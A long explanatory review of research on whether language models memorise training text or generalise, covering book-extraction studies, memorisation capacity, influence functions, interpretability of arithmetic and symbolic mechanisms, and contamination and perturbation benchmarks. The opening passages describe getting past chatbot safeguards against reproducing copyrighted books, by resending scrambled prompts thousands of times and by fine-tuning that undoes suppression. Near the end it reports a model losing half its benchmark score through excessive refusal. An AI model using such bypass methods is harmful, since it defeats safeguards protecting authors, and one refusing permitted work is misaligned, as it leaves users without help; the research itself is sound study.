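Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing training text, with mixed results. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models from 2025 the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the direct request. For Claude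 and GPT-4.1, the researchers sent versions with scrambled spelling and word order until one worked, which took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking.

*Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. In most of the experiments, the researchers recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. They recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

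Extraction can also work without any text from the book. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages from Haruki Murakami's novels. They then gave the models summaries of books by other authors and recovered up to about 90% of the words in some of those books.

That figure should be read cautiously because it combines 100 attempts per excerpt and counts any match of five words or more. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words. OLMo's apparent extractions were often spurious at a similar length of ten tokens, or about seven or eight words. Liu and colleagues found far fewer chance matches when they compared unrelated books, but the long runs are better evidence of memorization. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced runs of more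 than 50 words that together covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Before fine-tuning, it had produced no run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect. Neither set of novels contains the text of *The Handmaid's Tale*, so the model must have learned it during pretraining, and post-training had suppressed it without removing it.

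### How much text fits in a model

These results show that lookup is possible for some texts. How much a model can store determines whether lookup could explain most of what the model does.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization through compression. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a text the model predicts well needs few bits. The researchers trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence takes $64\times 11=704$ bits to write down and contains no grammar or arithmetic to learn. If a trained model compresses the sequence to 100 bits, the other 604 must be stored in its weights.

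They added up these savings over all the sequences and kept enlarging the training set until the total stopped rising. The maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Increasing the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

The number of bits stored per parameter depends on what the model has to store, so 3.6 is not a universal constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris's method with random labels instead of random sequences and got about 0.8 bits. The 2026 work still supports the finding that capacity grows in proportion to model size.

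For a rough comparison with real training data, take the example that Morris and colleagues give, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold

$$8\times10^{9}\times 3.6\approx 2.9\times10^{10}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 3.6 gigabytes. Suppose, generously, that a perfect compressor needed only one bit per token. The training text would then take $1.5\times10^{13}$ bits, about 520 times what the model can hold. The model could store at most 0.2% of its text word for word, and only if it used no capacity for anything else.

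The 3.6-bit estimate comes from models at least 400 times smaller, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A parameter stored with 32 bits can hold at most 32 bits of information, and even at that unreachable limit, the parameters could hold only 1.7% of the text.

The same arithmetic explains how a model can contain a whole novel. At one bit per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes up less than 1/200,000 of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. Which books a model memorises depends partly on how often their text is repeated in the training data. Famous passages appear on many websites, and Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorised the same ones.

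Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on ordinary web text memorised individual examples until they reached their storage capacity. With more data than that, they stored less about each example and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a network without room for separate examples has to use the same weights for what they have in common. With enough carefully deduplicated text, the models reproduced passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

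Morris and colleagues concluded that reproducing a text doesn't prove memorisation, since a model can also produce the answer to a sum it has never seen. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues reply that this is a reason to compare training text with similar unseen text, not to distrust extraction altogether as evidence of memorisation. The two findings are compatible, because Morris and colleagues removed from their training data the repetitions that make popular books easy to memorise.

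A model therefore can't be a lookup table for most of its training text. It could still work by interpolation or by swapping interchangeable parts, since both can use patterns that many examples share, without storing every sentence in full.

### Tracing an answer to documents

If a model has not stored most of its training text, that text must affect its answers in some other way. The direct way to measure one document's effect would be to remove it, retrain the model, and compare the answers. Doing this for millions of documents is infeasible, so researchers use influence functions to estimate how the answers would change.

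Let $f$ be the log-probability that the model gives to a particular answer, and let $L(x)$ be its error on a training document $x$. The estimated influence of the document on the answer is

$$I_f(x)=-\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x).$$

The last factor measures how the document changes each weight during training, and $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how much each weight affects the answer. The matrix $H$ corrects for the weights' joint effect on the training error. A positive score means that counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more likely. Apart from $H$, the score is the product of gradients in Domingos's proof.

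In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used this method to compare recalling facts with working out answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as $(7-4)\times 7$, the larger one solved simple equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps. Scoring a question against all the pretraining data would have taken about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers used a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

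For each question, the researchers ranked the documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they did find some of the worked steps in the sample, but in documents outside the top 500.

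Material about the method did rank highly for mathematics. Explanations or computer code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent between factual questions, and between control questions that were worded like the mathematical ones but required no calculation. Individual documents also usually mattered less for mathematics than for facts. A model can learn subtraction from thousands of pages, but it has to learn the year a particular library opened from the few that mention it.

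The main weakness is that the study searched only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so it could have missed influential pages containing the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, since it would mean that the models relied on very rare pages for some of the simplest arithmetic. They also ignored the influence of post-training and held part of the network fixed in their calculations. They tested only tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, so the results may not extend to harder problems.

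Influence scores are also estimates, and checking them takes a lot of computation. Ruis and colleagues ran a small check by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its estimates by retraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a comparison in which no attribution method was best for every purpose. In its own experiments, scientific and mathematical text became more influential late in pretraining, but they didn't test whether larger models also draw on procedures rather than stored answers.

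The study is good evidence that the models didn't look up their answers to these elementary problems. It doesn't show whether they learned a general method from the worked examples or estimated each answer from similar problems.

### New images from old patches

A theory describes the computation in diffusion models, a kind of image generator, well enough to predict individual outputs. These models learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start with pure noise and remove it a little at a time.

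Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. If $y$ is the noisy picture and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the training pictures, the mathematically ideal way to remove noise is, leaving out scale factors, to move $y$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(x_i-y),$$

where $w_i$ is larger the more $y$ resembles $x_i$. As $y$ gets closer to one training picture, that picture's weight grows and draws it closer still, until $y$ becomes a copy. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. Real models sometimes do this, but they also make pictures unlike any they were trained on.

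Kamb and Ganguli propose that the network's design prevents it from finding the ideal solution. A convolutional network, a common type for images, calculates the change to each pixel using only a small window around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. The best solution under these limits matches each window separately against patches from the training pictures. Different parts of the new picture can then come from different training pictures, and a patch from one corner can end up in another. In the finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

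The simplest example has two training pictures, one completely black and one completely white, and windows of three by three pixels. The rule then requires every pixel to have the majority colour of its window. A single black pixel on white breaks the rule, because eight of the nine pixels in its window are white. A black stripe two pixels wide satisfies the rule, and so does a fine checkerboard, where each pixel has the same colour as the four at the corners of its window. The number of permitted pictures grows exponentially with picture size, although the training set has only two.

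To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They used four collections of small images, showing digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The median $r^2$, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was about 0.9 or higher for each collection. Apart from the window size, which they fitted to the trained networks, the formula used only the training pictures. It also predicted mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Towards the end of the process the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one place without any information about how many there are elsewhere.

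This is literally pattern matching, since the network fills in each pixel according to how closely its surroundings match patches seen in training. Yet the resulting checkerboard is in neither training picture, so such models can do more than copy. The network arranged familiar patches in a new way, much as Chang and colleagues' networks answered new questions by recombining familiar parts.

Most modern image generators are harder to explain, because they also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For a network with attention trained on the everyday objects, Kamb and Ganguli found that their theory's predictions had a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies whole pictures. The network often seemed to turn the predicted patchwork into a recognisable object against a smoother background, which the theory does not explain.

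## What a trained network computes

Ruis and colleagues' influence scores could not establish whether a model had learned a general method. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such a method directly, in the numbers a network computes to produce an answer.

### How researchers find a mechanism

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and then units called neurons transform each vector separately. The response of an attention head or neuron to a particular input is called its activation. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

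*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 − 68 =" as its running example. Researchers first choose a quantity that the network ought to track, here the answer, 158. They then train a small separate program, called a probe, to read that quantity from the network's activations. In Meta's Llama3-8B, probes could read the answer reliably only at the last token, and only from layer 16 onwards.

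A probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A speedometer needle tracks a car's speed, but pushing the needle won't make the car go faster. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activity and see what happens to the output. In activation patching, they run a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and store its activations. Then they run the first prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored one, and let the calculation continue. If that component matters, 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely. In ablation, they switch off a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and check whether the model loses the ability they expected it to lose. Good experiments also make the same change to comparable components, where it should have no effect.

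The most demanding test is to edit a vector and check whether the output changes as predicted. If researchers think part of a vector stands for "68", they should be able to change it to "70" and get 156 as the network's answer.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation of a trained network concerns a very small one. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count returns to zero at 113, as hours do at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

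It soon gave the right answer for every training pair and did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. Thousands of passes through the data later, at around the ten-thousandth, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". When Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network, they found that it added numbers by rotating around a circle:

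1. It places each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the pair $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two positions into that of the sum with the rules of trigonometry. For the angles $\alpha=w_k a$ and $\beta=w_k b$, one such rule is
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$
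3. It gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums above 112 need no special treatment.
4. It adds up the scores for five values of $k$, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The last step is necessary because, for any single $k$, some wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113)\approx 0.998$, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The highest-scoring wrong answer differs from one value of $k$ to the next, so only the right answer scores that high for all five.

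Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. The error grew much larger when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output. It fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five, so the rest of the output had been interfering with the calculation.

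Because they knew the algorithm, the researchers could also track its development. At regular points in training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Between then and pass 9,400, the circular method gradually took over on the training pairs, but accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. In the last phase, the network lost its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delayed improvement on new pairs to noise from the memorised solution, which had masked the general one.

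Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all the weights, drove the change. It favours the circular method because that method needs smaller weights than storing each answer separately. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never switched to it. With enough training data, accuracy on the training pairs and new pairs rose together.

This small network is a counterexample to the strongest form of the pattern-matching claim. Two different numbers never give the same result when added to a third, so no number can be substituted for another, and every unseen pair lies outside coverage as Chang and colleagues define it. The network still answered these pairs correctly by using a general property of addition, which is one of the two ways they name for a model to go beyond pattern matching.

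It still generalizes only narrowly. All 113 numbers appeared in training, and only the pairs were new. The network cannot accept the number 114 as an input. Training also does not always produce the circular method. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found it in a different type of network, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which other training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

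### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nobody trained Llama3-8B specifically to do arithmetic, and its method is much less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues studied how it and three other open models add, subtract, multiply and divide two numbers. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last token, where neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. These parts account for 96% of the model's performance on these problems, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers are enough.

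Each neuron has a fixed vector $v_n$, which it adds to the running total in proportion to its activation $h_n$:

$$\text{output}=\sum_n h_n\,v_n.$$

A vector can raise the scores of some numbers and lower those of others, so the sum works like a vote. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second those of even numbers, and a third those of numbers with a 5 in the middle. Then 158 gets three votes, 168 gets two and 171 gets one. A few more such rules would separate 158 from 150, 152, 154 and 156, which also get three. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", and could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule.

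They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. The drop was partial because several rules support each answer. Switching off the neurons for all the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules.

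This is closer to what critics mean by pattern matching, because each neuron responds to a type of problem and makes plausible answers more likely. But the network isn't just looking up stored answers. Llama3-8B represents every number up to 1,000 as one token, which allows about half a million different additions, yet the researchers needed only 3,200 neurons to explain its answers. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 has also learned a rough form of subtraction, because it must respond alike to 226 − 68 and 940 − 775, which share no number.

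The clock network also adds up contributions to each answer's score, one set for each frequency, so calling it an algorithm and Llama's method a heuristic overstates the difference between them. They differ in reliability. The clock network's five frequencies follow from one rule and together give the right answer for nearly every pair. Llama's rules have gaps. For example, a neuron that responds to most even numbers may not respond to 226, or may add too little to the correct answer's score. When Llama made mistakes, more rules than usual applied to the problem, but their combined contribution to the right answer's score was slightly smaller.

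In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, the rules accumulated gradually, starting from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. The researchers saw nothing like grokking, in which a better method later replaces the early one.

Two features of the experiment may have encouraged this piecemeal approach. The models read a number like 226 as one token, so they can't easily work column by column. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read single digits might work differently. The models also had to give the answer as the next token, so they couldn't write out steps first.

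### Variables for arbitrary words

Arithmetic depends on particular numbers, whereas an abstract rule should work with any content. In the puzzle "cup tree cup, sand lamp sand, road fish …", the answer is "road" because each group has the form ABA. If the examples had been "cup tree tree" and "sand lamp lamp", the form would be ABB and the answer "fish". The words are arbitrary, so their meanings don't help. In 1999, Marcus, the critic from the first section, used rules of this kind to argue that seven-month-old infants learn more than statistical associations.

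Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to Llama3-70B, which solved 95% of them, and found three groups of attention heads at work:

- In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens within each example. At the second "cup", they look back to the first one and pass on its position in the group, with little about the word itself. The result is a label for the role, A or B.
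- In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the sequence of labels. After ABA and ABA, an unfinished AB needs another A.
- In the late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word has the role A in the unfinished group, and produce "road".

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of puzzles whose examples ended with the same word in different roles. The final "cup" is an A in "cup tree cup" and a B in "tree cup cup". When they patched activations of the first two groups of heads from one puzzle into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the other rule. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers as a control, they had to switch off almost every head to get the same effect.

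Language models also contain ordinary induction heads, which complete patterns literally by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever came after it. These are mostly different from the symbolic induction heads, as the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.13$).

Yang and colleagues consider their results strikingly at odds with the view that models are stochastic parrots. The results do contradict that view for this task, since copying word sequences cannot solve puzzles made of arbitrary words. But the task is very simple, and the labels are not perfectly abstract, because the vectors for the roles still contain some information about the particular words. The researchers suggest this may be why models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

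Whether such a mechanism develops depends on the training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on similar puzzles. Symbol abstraction heads appeared again, but the networks rotated their internal vectors by an amount that depended on the rule instead of developing the other two groups. They then edited the network's vector for the role, changing A to B, and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never switched in networks trained on 200 examples and always switched in those trained on 100,000.

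In one experiment, the researchers restricted some words to role A during training and others to role B. The more words they restricted, the less the network needed the rule, because it could learn which words go in which role. Accuracy on ordinary test puzzles stayed near the maximum throughout, but the share of answers that switched after the edit fell from 98% when no words were restricted to almost zero when all of them were. Networks trained on a small vocabulary with every word restricted also failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Two networks can therefore get the same high score on ordinary puzzles when only one has learned the rule.

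Data diversity mattered more than network type. When Li and Webb removed transformer features that seem suited to handling symbols, the same edit still worked in 90 to 100% of cases. Some networks with small vocabularies began with a statistical shortcut and developed the symbolic mechanism only after much longer training, as the clock network had.

### An equation in place of the network's vectors

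The heads that Yang and colleagues found solve one kind of puzzle. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly how a network records the position of each word or number. If it only added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it could not tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

An old proposal by one of the team, Paul Smolensky, solves this problem by giving each element, or filler, a vector $f_i$ and each position, or role, a vector $r_i$. Their tensor product $f_i\otimes r_i$ is a table containing every number in the first vector multiplied by every number in the second. Let "cats" be $(1,2)$, "dogs" $(3,1)$, the subject role $(1,0)$ and the object role $(0,1)$. Adding the products gives

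$$\text{cats chase dogs}:\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{dogs chase cats}:\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

if one leaves out the verb. The words are the same, but the tables differ, and each word can be read off from its column. McCoy and colleagues allow for one further step, which stretches and shifts the table into a vector of the required size:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b.$$

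They tested whether this equation could replace the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each task they chose a set of roles, such as "adjective describing the object", and fitted the equation to the model's own vectors. Then they gave the model new problems and replaced the vectors for each problem's tokens with the equation's output at all 25 layers. The model produced its answer from these replacements, with the vectors for the instructions and fixed wording left unchanged.

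The six tasks covered four domains. In arithmetic, the model worked out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3. In logic, it chose the conclusion that follows from two premises. In computer code, it predicted what a short program does to a list of letters. In language, it turned sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. The original model got 76% of the logic problems right and at least 94% on every other task. With the equation in place, accuracy was almost the same, and the largest loss was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

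The researchers also used the equation to make precise edits. In −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the term for "3 in this position" and added the term for "8 in this position". The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model then behaved as if the sentence had described the economists as polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

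Several results suggest that the equation doesn't fit merely because it has so many adjustable numbers. It did worse in every task when its roles ignored word order. In every task except arithmetic, it also worked for combinations of word and role that the researchers had withheld while fitting it, which it could do only if the model itself combines words and roles in a regular way.

The finding concerns how the model represents a problem. The equation doesn't work out the answer. The rest of the network still had to do that, and McCoy and colleagues leave open how. A system that swaps interchangeable parts would also need to track where each part is, so the result is compatible with some kinds of pattern matching, but it rules out the idea that the model registers only which words occur together.

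The symbols are also approximate. In another test, the researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct a complicated sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. The decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% of the time with the equation's versions, although it had never seen those in training. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow the symbolic pattern with some deviations, which may be noise or may help the model handle less regular parts of language.

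### Accurate directions without a map

A network can also perform very well without any such internal order. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as "east, north". The networks never saw a map. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from its activations.

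These successes are weak evidence that the network had learned the street plan. Vafa and colleagues show why with a variant of Connect 4 played on a grid 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal next move in over 99% of positions because columns rarely fill up.

Their stricter test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Anyone with a map would see that both routes can continue in the same ways. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, while one trained on random wanderings, with far more data, scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the second network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. Random errors could not explain this, since correct routes with equally many random errors added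 produced a map much closer to the real one.

They then forced the networks off course by sometimes replacing a chosen turn with another legal one. The table gives the share of journeys that still ended in a valid route.

| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on shortest routes** | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| **Trained on random wanderings** | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

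The first row is what we would expect if the pattern-matching claim were true. That network was trained on shortest routes, which never include a wrong turn and a recovery, so it failed when a detour put it in an unfamiliar situation, even though the streets were the same. The second row supports the claim less clearly, because that network handled detours at half of all turns while its implied map was still incoherent. A system can therefore be robust without a fully consistent model of its world. As in Li and Webb's puzzles, more varied data led to better generalisation.

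Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. It scored 0.21 on this consistency test. Current models would need to be given the same test, because their results can't be inferred from GPT-4's score.

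### From these cases to current models

The clock network and the puzzle heads show that training can produce mechanisms that work on new content. They don't show how much of a chatbot's everyday output comes from such mechanisms, because the researchers chose tasks for which they already knew what a good mechanism would look like. Nikankin and colleagues also looked for the arithmetic neurons using only problems that the models got right, and Yang and colleagues did the same with their puzzles. This is a sensible way to study how models succeed, but it leaves out the cases in which a model uses a cruder method.

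The methods also depend on human guesses. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule themselves, and they warn that people tend to impose their own concepts on a network. McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles. Both methods could miss a mechanism that matches no human concept.

Larger networks are also harder to explain. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer. McCoy and colleagues used over 3,000 hours of processor time to study GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks with short, formulaic inputs. They could study only models whose weights are public, and they picked ones small enough to run on a single processor. Larger models might have more general mechanisms or just more heuristics, and none of these experiments can show which.

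Finding orderly symbols inside a network doesn't guarantee that it will handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may build orderly vectors only for combinations it has already seen. Its inner workings would then look systematic until it was tested on unfamiliar problems.

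## How models do on altered and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can test a model without seeing its weights, so they can study even the largest commercial systems. They usually take a problem that the model solves, keep the method of solution, and change the names, numbers, wording or story. Suppose the original problem is to add up Anna's 17 apples and 25 pears, and the altered version is to add up Boris's 23 coins and 48 stamps. Anyone who can add will do equally well on both, but a system that has only stored "42" will get the second one wrong.

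If accuracy falls, something about the surface of the problem affected the model's answers. The altered problem may be further from the training data, but it may also be harder or less clear. Sánchez Salido and colleagues, for example, replace the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers", so a model can't recognise the right option by its wording. But this also makes the question harder for a well-prepared student, who has to reject every other option instead of finding the right one.

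### Test questions in the training data

High accuracy on an unaltered test can also be misleading, because the training data may have included the questions or their answers. This is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't memorized the answers. Many benchmarks, the standard problem sets for comparing models, are on the web, where developers also collect training text.

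SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, shows how hard contamination is to avoid. Its 500 problems come from 12 public software projects. The model is given a report of a real bug and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies a set of hidden automatic tests. The original repairs are public. According to its guide *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI deletes each project's later history from the copy the model works on, so the model can't look up the repair there. It could still reproduce a repair it saw in training.

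OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark. The company used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, over 15 turns per problem. All three produced details of some problems that could have come only from training. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix and details of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

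For the audit, experienced engineers also reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Such faults lower the score of a model that was not trained on the original repair. They also expose contamination, because a model that was trained on it can supply the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", and the model's chain of thought identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

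OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to anyone's score. GPT-5 was also given the correct repairs during the questioning and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

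### New numbers in school problems

Writing new versions of old questions avoids simple contamination. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new tests of 100 questions each, then ran 25 models on them.

Many models did worse on the altered questions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% on the original questions to an average of 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching questions to similar ones from training, and noted that contamination could explain part of the fall.

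The statistics are weaker than this conclusion needs. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it telling that a model's score varied from one new paper to the next. But a solver with a 79% chance of getting each question right would vary as well, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79\times 0.21}{100}}\approx 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. Gemma's was 3. A pupil who understands the method but makes careless slips would show similar variation. The score on the 100 original questions is also subject to chance, which the researchers' significance test ignored. They concede in an appendix that under the test their critics prefer, the falls are not statistically significant.

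In a second experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems longer. For example, they took a question about the price of a phone call and added a cheaper rate after 25 minutes, then a discount on bills above $10. With two such additions, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell to 44.8%, while the early reasoning model o1-preview still scored 94%. They interpreted the drops in accuracy as further evidence of pattern matching, but a longer problem gives any solver more chances to make a mistake.

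Their third experiment avoids this difficulty by adding a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Overall, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% without the remarks to 18% with them. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, generally did not restore their accuracy.

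School problems rarely include a number that the pupil should ignore, so a reader may reasonably assume that every number matters. This makes some questions in the set ambiguous, and the study has no human scores for comparison. But ambiguity can't excuse every error. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that they were 10% cheaper last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

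All these models are now old, and later tests suggest that newer ones are much less sensitive to wording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, at increasing strengths. Paraphrases and format changes, which had disrupted earlier models, had little effect on the stronger models tested. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made 13 kinds of change to the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two small open models.

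The same benchmark also shows that a drop in score can reveal little about reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which the study discusses as a problem of excessive refusal. A refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong calculation does, but it isn't evidence that the model can't do the mathematics. Gemini's accuracy dropped to 65% when the letters of a problem ran vertically, perhaps only because the model had trouble reading them.

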